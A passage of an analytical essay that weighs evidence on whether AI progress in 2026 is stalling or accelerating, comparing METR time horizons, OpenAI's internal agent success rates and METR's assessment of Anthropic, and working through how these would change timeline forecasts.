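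Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. It could account for the steeper line in 2024, but not for horizons continuing to double every four months in 2025, when frontier models were already well within HCAST's range. Still, it makes the ECI's match with METR's chart weaker evidence of acceleration than such a match would normally be. The same mechanism could also produce a false slowdown if the tasks in a new suite separated models less sharply than the old ones did.

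Whether the curve bends therefore depends on the scale as well as on AI progress. Ge and colleagues' inflection point, in particular, is the date when the horizon gained the most minutes per day. On a logarithmic scale the same curve has no inflection point, so someone who thinks doublings are the natural unit has no reason to care about that date.

If progress stops completely, new models are no better than old ones on any scale that ranks models correctly, whether it counts minutes, doublings or ECI points. The ceiling in Ge and colleagues' curve implied such a stop, so later models could refute it without anyone agreeing on a unit of capability. But a claim that growth has halved or doubled holds only for the scale used to measure it.

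Claims about particular kinds of work also avoid the problem, because how often a model can finish a four-hour programming task is a matter of fact. Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting the estimated chance of success across model releases, with one line for each task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. In a stall, the lines would be flat at every length where success is still well below 100%.

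## Has progress on real work stalled while test scores rose?

OpenAI has almost the kind of data that Nguyen and Fithian propose. It records how often its coding agents succeed on tasks from its own researchers, grouped by how long each task would take a person. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published the first of these figures, for January to July, which let outsiders begin to compare progress on actual research work with progress on tests.

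The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made that comparison in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and found a large gap. He put the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at roughly 15 minutes over those seven months, with July close to the average. For a benchmark figure over the same period, he converted ECI scores into horizons, counting every five points as one doubling. That gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the 15-minute figure, and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

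More data came out two months later, including a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The benchmark-based estimates were about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's claim that the gap is widening rests on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. Google's chart covers only one period, so it provides evidence of the gap's size but not its growth.

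The 16-minute figure is higher than the one from OpenAI's own data because Naam corrected for failures that may not be the agents' fault, such as when researchers give them ambiguous or unsolvable tasks or when their tools break. Naam says the correction makes little difference to his conclusions. But because of it, the change from 15 minutes in September to 16 in November doesn't measure growth, especially since OpenAI also updated its method in between.

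### How OpenAI counts a success

In OpenAI's November report, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A success means that the agent finished without anyone stepping in (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers*, 2026). That condition matters a lot for long tasks, because in the September data people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

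The time ranges for these tasks rest on estimates of human effort, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also points out, because nobody timed a person doing them. METR found that one in five of its own estimates was more than four times too high or too low, and the top of each of OpenAI's ranges is only twice the bottom. If OpenAI's estimates are about as inaccurate, many tasks are in the wrong range, which makes success seem to depend less on task length than it does.

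For the September figures, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged whether each task had succeeded. The published rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported rate would be 30 out of 70, or 43%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 60%. Open-ended work is probably more common among the uncertain tasks, so OpenAI's data may be somewhat skewed toward work that is easy to check, as the benchmarks are.

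### Two horizons from the same figures

Naam describes near-stagnation and OpenAI describes a doubling, but they are looking at different parts of the same curve. A rough reconstruction shows how both can be right. METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, h and β, and OpenAI's two time ranges provide two points for each month. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours, and √(4 × 8), or 5.7 hours. Rearranging METR's formula gives

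ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t)

For March, the left-hand side is −1.21 at 2.8 hours and −1.90 at 5.7 hours. The task length doubles between the two points, so the slope β is 0.69/ln 2, or 1.0. For October, the values at the same two lengths are −0.16 and −0.62, so β is 0.66. The horizons are calculated from these slopes.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
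| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew by 1.4 doublings in seven months, not much slower than the trend in METR's chart. The 80% horizon grew by less than 0.4 doublings because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. The earlier and later curves predict the following success rates at different task lengths.

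| Human time for the task | March | October | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 81% | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 73% | 10 |
| 1 hour | 46% | 63% | 17 |
| 2.8 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 |
| 5.7 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 |

Only the last two rows come from OpenAI, and the rest depend on the curve having the right shape. One of OpenAI's ranges for short tasks allows a partial check. Naam reports that from January to July, agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks under 15 minutes. The March curve gives 86% for an eight-minute task, near the middle of that range, and its 80% horizon of 13 minutes is close to Naam's 15. This supports the March curve but does not test the October one.

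The 80% horizon from the October curve is also very sensitive to small errors. If the success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and it would have doubled about every eight months since March instead of every 19. If the rate had been 37%, the 80% horizon would be under ten minutes, shorter than in March. The 50% horizon would stay between 126 and 139 minutes. So the reconstruction is decent evidence that the 50% horizon grew, but the apparent standstill at 80% needs support from results on short tasks. Naam's finding of slow growth from June to October provides some.

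### Failures that better models don't fix

Agents improved a lot on three-hour tasks and little on ten-minute ones, perhaps partly because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If a three-hour task consisted of twelve 15-minute steps, and an agent had an independent 80% chance of completing each one, it would finish the whole task only 7% of the time. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of three-hour tasks in October. They may notice and repair many of their own mistakes, but some short tasks probably also fail because the request was unclear or the agent lacked access to something it needed.

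Failures of this kind limit how high the success rate can go, and the 80% threshold is closer to that limit than the 50% threshold. If one task in ten had been impossible in both months, counting only feasible tasks would raise the agents' October success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 46% to 51%. Correcting all four of OpenAI's rates in this way and redrawing the curves raises the 80% horizon from 13 to 15 minutes in March and from 16 to 26 minutes in October. The 80% horizon then doubles every nine months instead of every 19.

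The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows that Naam's correction can affect the growth rate more than the size of the gap. A horizon of 26 minutes would still be about a twentieth of the benchmark estimate of about nine hours. The same correction changes the doubling time at 50% by only about half a month.

### The tasks changed as well as the agents

METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the agents get better. OpenAI reported in its September post that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. If the October tasks were harder than the March tasks of the same length, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

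This could especially affect short tasks. A researcher who once gave an agent ten small, routine jobs may now combine them into one assignment of several hours. The remaining short tasks would then be the odd or awkward ones, so success on them could stay flat even if the agents had improved. OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm this.

Changes in delegation can also exaggerate progress, as OpenAI itself warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeed much more often at some kinds of work than at others, as the rates below show. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the rates for communication and analysis, which cover August to October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives those for technical questions and for building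 environments.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

These differences are large enough that a change in the mix of tasks could produce the whole measured improvement. If the rates in the table applied to tasks of two to four hours and never changed, researchers who delegated only serving code in March would have seen 25% success. If monitoring had then grown to 39% of the tasks by October, success would have risen to 46%.

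The real shift was surely less extreme, but it may have been in the same direction. OpenAI reports that agents' work on monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, grew notably between January and August. Monitoring may also take a person hours mainly because the training run takes hours. If so, more monitoring would raise the success rate on long tasks and flatten the curve even if the agents had not improved at difficult work.

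By October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Someone watching four agents has less time to step in on each one, so more tasks may end without intervention because nobody was looking. If the result is good, OpenAI's measure counts this as a gain in autonomy.

### What the factor of 33 compares

Naam compares an estimate extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's tasks, and he acknowledged in September that the two are not like for like. The highest 80% horizon he cites from METR itself is three hours in his first essay and four in his second, both for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is 15 times 16 minutes, which accounts for about four of the roughly five doublings in the factor of 33 without extrapolation, and the ECI rule adds the last one.

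METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR's times come from skilled people who were new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI says only that its lengths are the estimated time a human would take. If that human is a researcher who already knows the company's code, adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would shrink the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. Naam correctly replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, but the remaining 3.3-fold gap would be less than two doublings.

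The choice of success rate also accounts for some of the gap. At a 50% success rate, METR's figure for Astra is about 40 hours, 18 times the reconstruction's 133 minutes for October. In March, METR's record was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 14 times the reconstruction's 51 minutes. These comparisons mix companies and task suites, and the error in the Opus 4.6 figure alone is larger than the change from 14 to 18, so they don't clearly show the gap widening at 50%.

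The remaining difference is probably real. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. Benchmark designers mostly avoid such tasks because a computer cannot score them. Models did poorly on METR's recent tests of judgment, which suggests that leaving these tasks out matters.

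How easily a task can be checked does not fully explain how well AI does at it, though. OpenAI's agents did better at communication, which is hard to score, than at writing serving code, which can be checked by running it. A lenient classifier could be the reason, since flaws in a message are easier to miss than a crash. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

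If benchmarks always favored checkable tasks to the same degree, they would overstate models' abilities by the same factor every year. The gap between benchmark results and real work would widen only if models improved faster on checkable tasks than on others. This is plausible, because companies can train models by trial and reward most easily where a computer can check the answer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. Attempts to measure that difference include simulated vending machines and a real cafe with an AI manager, but they are still far from a standard test.

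### More code, fewer extra releases

Success rates on delegated tasks don't measure how much useful work gets produced. Independent evidence from software development suggests that the gain in useful work is smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

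Such a difference can arise even if AI is very good at coding, because a release also needs planning, review and testing. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the other work takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, so developers can release 30% more. This is an illustration that uses 36% because it matches the result, and the study did not test this explanation. But it shows why a small rise in releases is weak evidence that AI's coding ability has stopped growing.

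OpenAI expects the same in research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, and more experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Checking results also takes time. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error, and revised fourteen others the same day.

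Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on an AI classifier. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding office hours. This suggests that agents took over real work, but the evidence is about technical help, which is one of the things agents do best.

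In a small internal survey at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a 2024 model, according to Infobae. That is strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers see progress since 2024, but we can learn little from it about the months since March.

At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind these figures came from Claude itself. Naam points out that the data include no cases of AI completing such work fully autonomously. Agents at OpenAI also took on much more of the work, and people remained necessary there too.

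### Which success rate matters?

The improvement on long tasks is valuable to a researcher who can check results quickly, even though the agent still fails at more than half of them. Suppose an agent attempts a three-hour task, checking the result takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task by hand if the agent has failed. At March's success rate of 23%, delegation saves an average of 21 minutes per task. At October's rate of 46%, it saves 63 minutes, about three times as much.

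For some goals, even a low success rate is enough. Lewis's essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success would be transformative and a higher success rate would be a bonus. Reliability matters much more when nobody checks the work, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Naam is mainly interested in whether AI could improve itself without human help, which would require it to complete long chains of research tasks. For that question, the 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% horizon, and even 80% may be too low.

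The data therefore don't support a stall in the strict sense. Success on tasks of several hours roughly doubled in seven months. A changing mix of tasks may account for part of that, but falling demand for human technical support also suggests progress. The data do support the narrower claim that agents' reliability on short tasks at OpenAI improved slowly in 2026. Naam is also right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long these agents can work unaided at a high success rate.

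The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it keeps growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at a doubling every four months, a constant gap would put real work 20 months behind the benchmarks. If the 80% horizon really doubled only every 19 months, those five doublings would take about eight years. The two time ranges are far too imprecise to choose between these figures. OpenAI could narrow them by giving each new model the same sample of old research tasks, with the unsolvable ones removed, and publishing the results by length and kind of work.

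## What could slow the pace, and what could raise it?

How much a period without measured gains should change a forecast depends on how likely a slowdown seemed beforehand. There have been too few past lulls to establish that likelihood, but the causes of progress provide more evidence.

### Reinforcement learning started small

Epoch AI links the faster progress since 2024 to reasoning models, which companies train with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models. At first this training used little computing power, or compute, so companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. They can't do that forever. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every year while the total triples, it will take up all of the company's training compute in just under four years.

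| Year | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 11% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 10,000 | impossible |

After year 3, the company can't keep raising the share of its compute that goes to reinforcement learning, so compute for reinforcement learning can soon grow only as fast as total compute. Its growth then slows from tenfold a year (3.3 doublings) to threefold (1.6 doublings). If each doubling brings the same gain, progress from this source roughly halves.

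For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. METR's November results show no slowdown so far, but they don't refute the prediction, which is mainly about 2027.

If the doubling time returns to seven months as predicted, models will keep the gains they made at the faster pace. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce 3.4 more doublings than two years at seven months, which is about two years' worth of progress at the slower pace. The horizon would still grow by 0.9 doublings in half a year, so the return to seven months wouldn't look like a stop. The argument therefore supports a prediction of slower growth much more strongly than a prediction of a stall.

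The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Part of his concern is the compute that models use while they answer. A company can improve results by letting a model work longer, but customers then pay more for each task, and Ord argues that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people. For example, a person paid $75 an hour earns $3,000 for a task that takes a week. Raising a model's cost for that task from $1 to $100 may be worthwhile, but another hundredfold increase, to $10,000, would make the model more expensive than the person.

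Falling prices weaken this argument. If the same computation costs a tenth as much next year, a model can do ten times as much on the same budget. Ord's limit therefore restricts how fast companies can increase the compute per answer but doesn't set a maximum.

### Chips, power and money

US spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), as reported in *Import AI 459*. They estimate that spending grew by over 140% a year and computing capacity by over 200%. Capacity grew faster because a dollar bought roughly 25% more computing each year.

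At the same growth rate, spending would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $3.1 trillion in 2028, the latter roughly a tenth of US GDP. Much more growth after that seems hard to fund.

We can estimate the effect of slower spending by assuming, unrealistically, that time horizons depend only on compute. If horizons double every four months, they double three times a year. Compute capacity triples in that time, which is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling of compute corresponds to about 1.9 doublings of the time horizon.

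| Yearly growth in compute spending | Yearly growth in capacity | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 140% | 200% | 4 months |
| 100% | 150% | 5 months |
| 50% | 88% | 7 months |
| None | 25% | 20 months |

The last row shows that progress can slow sharply even if compute doesn't shrink. But better algorithms also contribute to progress, so the table exaggerates the effect of compute. The table would be more accurate if researchers needed ever more compute to find those algorithms.

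Electricity could limit the growth of computing capacity before money does. If each year capacity triples and chips do 40% more computing per unit of energy (an invented figure), the power needed grows 2.1-fold a year. A company that uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about ten gigawatts three years later. Power plants and grid connections can take more than three years to build.

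Sales growth is the best evidence against the argument about money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Compute spending grew only 2.4-fold a year, so customers could pay for a growing share of it. But much of the increase in revenue came from Anthropic, and Todd considers it an open question whether the company can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

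METR saw no evidence in Anthropic's internal data that shortages of training compute, compute for experiments, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress within 12 months. METR isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times during the work. Zvi also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding is still evidence against a slowdown caused by a lack of compute in early 2027, but it doesn't address how companies would pay for the compute they need in 2028.

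### What METR found at Anthropic

The same assessment, which METR published on 5 November 2026, is the main evidence that the pace has risen. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did about 15 interviews and received scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the two sets of benchmarks, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with a public one. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits a two-piece line to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

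METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the assessment that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October. As the newest points, they strongly influence the later slope.

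METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version of the analysis still showed progress at around twice the old rate. One odd model or test is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but a cause that affects every version, such as a slow start at Anthropic, still could have.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have driven much of Anthropic's progress, as long as it also did so before October 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they can't explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, the pace without AI would be about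 1.2 times the old one, instead of 1.9 times.

### Do the reports from staff support a doubling?

In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons, including its sample size and framing.

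Even a true factor of 12 could fit with a doubled pace. Research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments need compute. A common way to model this is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, L is the amount of thinking, K is the compute for experiments, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. With ρ = −0.4, an illustrative value, twelve times as much thinking and unchanged compute give only 2.6 times the output. Unlimited thinking would give 5.7 times.

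The amount of code gives a different estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that this means each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with the argument, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

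A simple calculation shows why the assumption matters. If researchers always spend a third of their time on coding, a standard economic model predicts that eight times as much code doubles their output (8^(1/3) = 2). If half the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and output is about 1.6 times as high. That happens to match the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* for the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026. An individual speed-up of 1.6 or 2 would not by itself double the company's pace, because compute doesn't double with it.

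### How far can outsiders check the result?

The report is heavily redacted because METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information from the full version of about 100 pages. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to publish its overall conclusions. According to the translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

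Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is plausible, but it also means that Anthropic is least willing to share the evidence most useful for testing METR's claim about causes.

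METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access and free use of their models. It also disputed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR concluded that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez gives METR's own result from the private August data as 1.97, so Anthropic's wording was literally true but did not show how close the figure was to two.

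Anthropic has a stake in that number because of a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the increase. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that the company said in a later filing that it had crossed it. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, had already reached the same conclusion from METR's public version.

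### Catching up, spending more or a single jump

A company that starts 11 months behind its rivals and catches up within a year makes 1.9 years of progress in that year, while the frontier moves at its usual speed. Anthropic started from behind, and Naam attributes much of its acceleration to catching up. METR found that the acceleration looks smaller when it compares Anthropic with other companies instead of with Anthropic's own past. METR lists an unusually slow start as one reason its estimate could be too high, and says Anthropic's models may also have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

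The public record fits this objection. Epoch AI dates the last clear change of pace in the ECI record to April 2024. The record rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and a doubled pace would have added about 34. Measurement noise can't explain a difference that large.

But Anthropic appears to have moved ahead, judging by its three unreleased models, and if so, catching up can't be the whole explanation. Rivals may also have stronger unreleased models, so the size of its lead is unclear. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the catching-up explanation with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but wrote that the result had convinced him. If Anthropic now leads and keeps its doubled pace, the public ECI record should rise by nearly 30 points a year once it releases these models. A rise of 15 points in 2027 would favour the sceptics.

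Toby Ord accepts the scores but attributes part of the gain to Mythos's much larger training run, since such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before.

A one-off jump seems about the right size to explain the difference between Ord's reading and METR's. In Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend that rose by 13.6 points a year, a lead of 0.4 years. Subtracting that lead from the 1.9 years of progress leaves 1.5, close to Ord's 1.4. The next 12 months can show which reading fits better, because a one-off jump won't repeat. Ord's reading predicts about 1.4 years of progress in that time, and METR's predicts about 1.9.

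Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of the evidence Anthropic didn't redact. That is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders can't use it to decide between 1.4 and 1.9.

Todd had also suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain Mythos. This can be consistent with METR's finding about compute, because a company can do one very large training run and follow it with smaller increases. Compute then grows at its usual average rate while the scores jump in the middle, and a two-piece line that starts just before the jump will be too steep.

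The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano raise a broader objection. Naam reports their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis doesn't settle how much came from AI. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics likewise point out that spending on compute is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

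Training compute is the only input for which METR ruled out faster growth. Companies also spend on staff, data, experiments and the AI agents that do research. An economist counts the money spent on agents as a rising input, while METR counts it as AI assistance, so both can be partly right. This matters for forecasts because acceleration of this kind would weaken if spending grew more slowly.

There is good evidence that Anthropic sped up and decent evidence that it doubled its pace, though the second claim depends on trusting METR. There is little evidence that the whole industry doubled its pace. All of these estimates concern tasks that are easy to check, but METR notes that the index may sometimes understate gains. In mathematics, for example, scores have not been rising much faster, even though AI has begun to help solve famous open problems.

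### Does the speed-up feed itself?

A better AI can help build the next one sooner, and that one can help more. According to METR's *Notes*, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 post by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a paper on whether this feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. A doubled pace of progress wouldn't show that the feedback is that strong, because the next gains may also be harder to find.

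Suppose Anthropic now makes in 12 months the progress that used to take two years, and call that amount of progress one block. Each block makes AI better at research but also uses up some of the easier ideas. The table shows three possible balances between the two effects.

| Change in speed after each block | First block | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
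| Unchanged | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 20% slower | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months |

All three rows start with the same doubled pace. The top row is the sequence Rodriguez describes, and its total never exceeds two years, no matter how many blocks are added. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year also assumes that acceleration compounds. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which slightly favours the top row. But the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether Anthropic's speed is still increasing.

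Naam estimated in September that the loop in which AI progress produces better AI researchers, and so more progress, would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If each point of progress leads to s further points this way, the loop sustains itself when s is at least 1, so Naam's estimate puts s between 0.1 and 0.2. Ten points of progress from human work would then grow to a total of between 11.1 and 12.5 points.

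METR's later figures imply a stronger loop. In this simple model, s equals the share of all current progress that comes from AI. With a ratio of 1.9 and 80% of the acceleration due to AI, that share is 0.72/1.9, or 38%. With Ord's ratio of 1.4 and the same 80%, it is 23%. The loop would still need to be 2.6 to 4.4 times stronger for s to reach 1. But s was close to zero a few years ago and is probably rising as companies hand over more of their research to AI. Limited compute for experiments could stop that rise, as in the example where unlimited thinking raises output only 5.7-fold.

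### What a six-month lull would do to forecasts

Forecasters disagree by decades, and they don't all forecast the same event. Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which AI plausibly does nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. In February, METR published Kwa's model, which has only eight parameters and predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

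In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which an AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does.

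| Forecast | Current date | After a six-month delay, if the old pace returns |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: nearly full automation of research at Anthropic | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Kwa: 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 | 2032 or 2033 |
| Superforecasters: AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 2047 or 2048 |
| Experts: AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2050 or 2051 |

The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons more directly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, and Naam reports that in recent updates its leaders still predict a singularity fairly soon. In their original scenario, AI 2027, research reaches twice its normal speed early in 2027. METR's finding would put Anthropic a few months ahead of that schedule, and a six-month lull would put it behind.

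In the project's model, a lull treated as a one-off delay would push every later date back by six months. If the forecasters also lengthened the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months, a milestone seven doublings away would move back another three and a half months. The lull might also make them less confident that growth will be faster than exponential, which could push back the model's date for automated coding by as much as two decades.

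A six-month lull would most change forecasts of a takeoff within a year. After METR's assessment, Shlegeris gave about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year. If the lull were five times as likely without such a takeoff as with one (an invented ratio), it would lower that chance to 9%. Ryan Greenblatt called the assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, and he would presumably have to reverse much of that update.

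The institute's panel gives judgements, so there is no formula for calculating the effect of a lull. But its median date already allows for a long slowdown. If the horizon doubled every four months from 2026 to 2050, it would double 72 times. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 is therefore probably not extrapolating the current pace, and six months without measured gains would surprise that expert much less than they would surprise Shlegeris.
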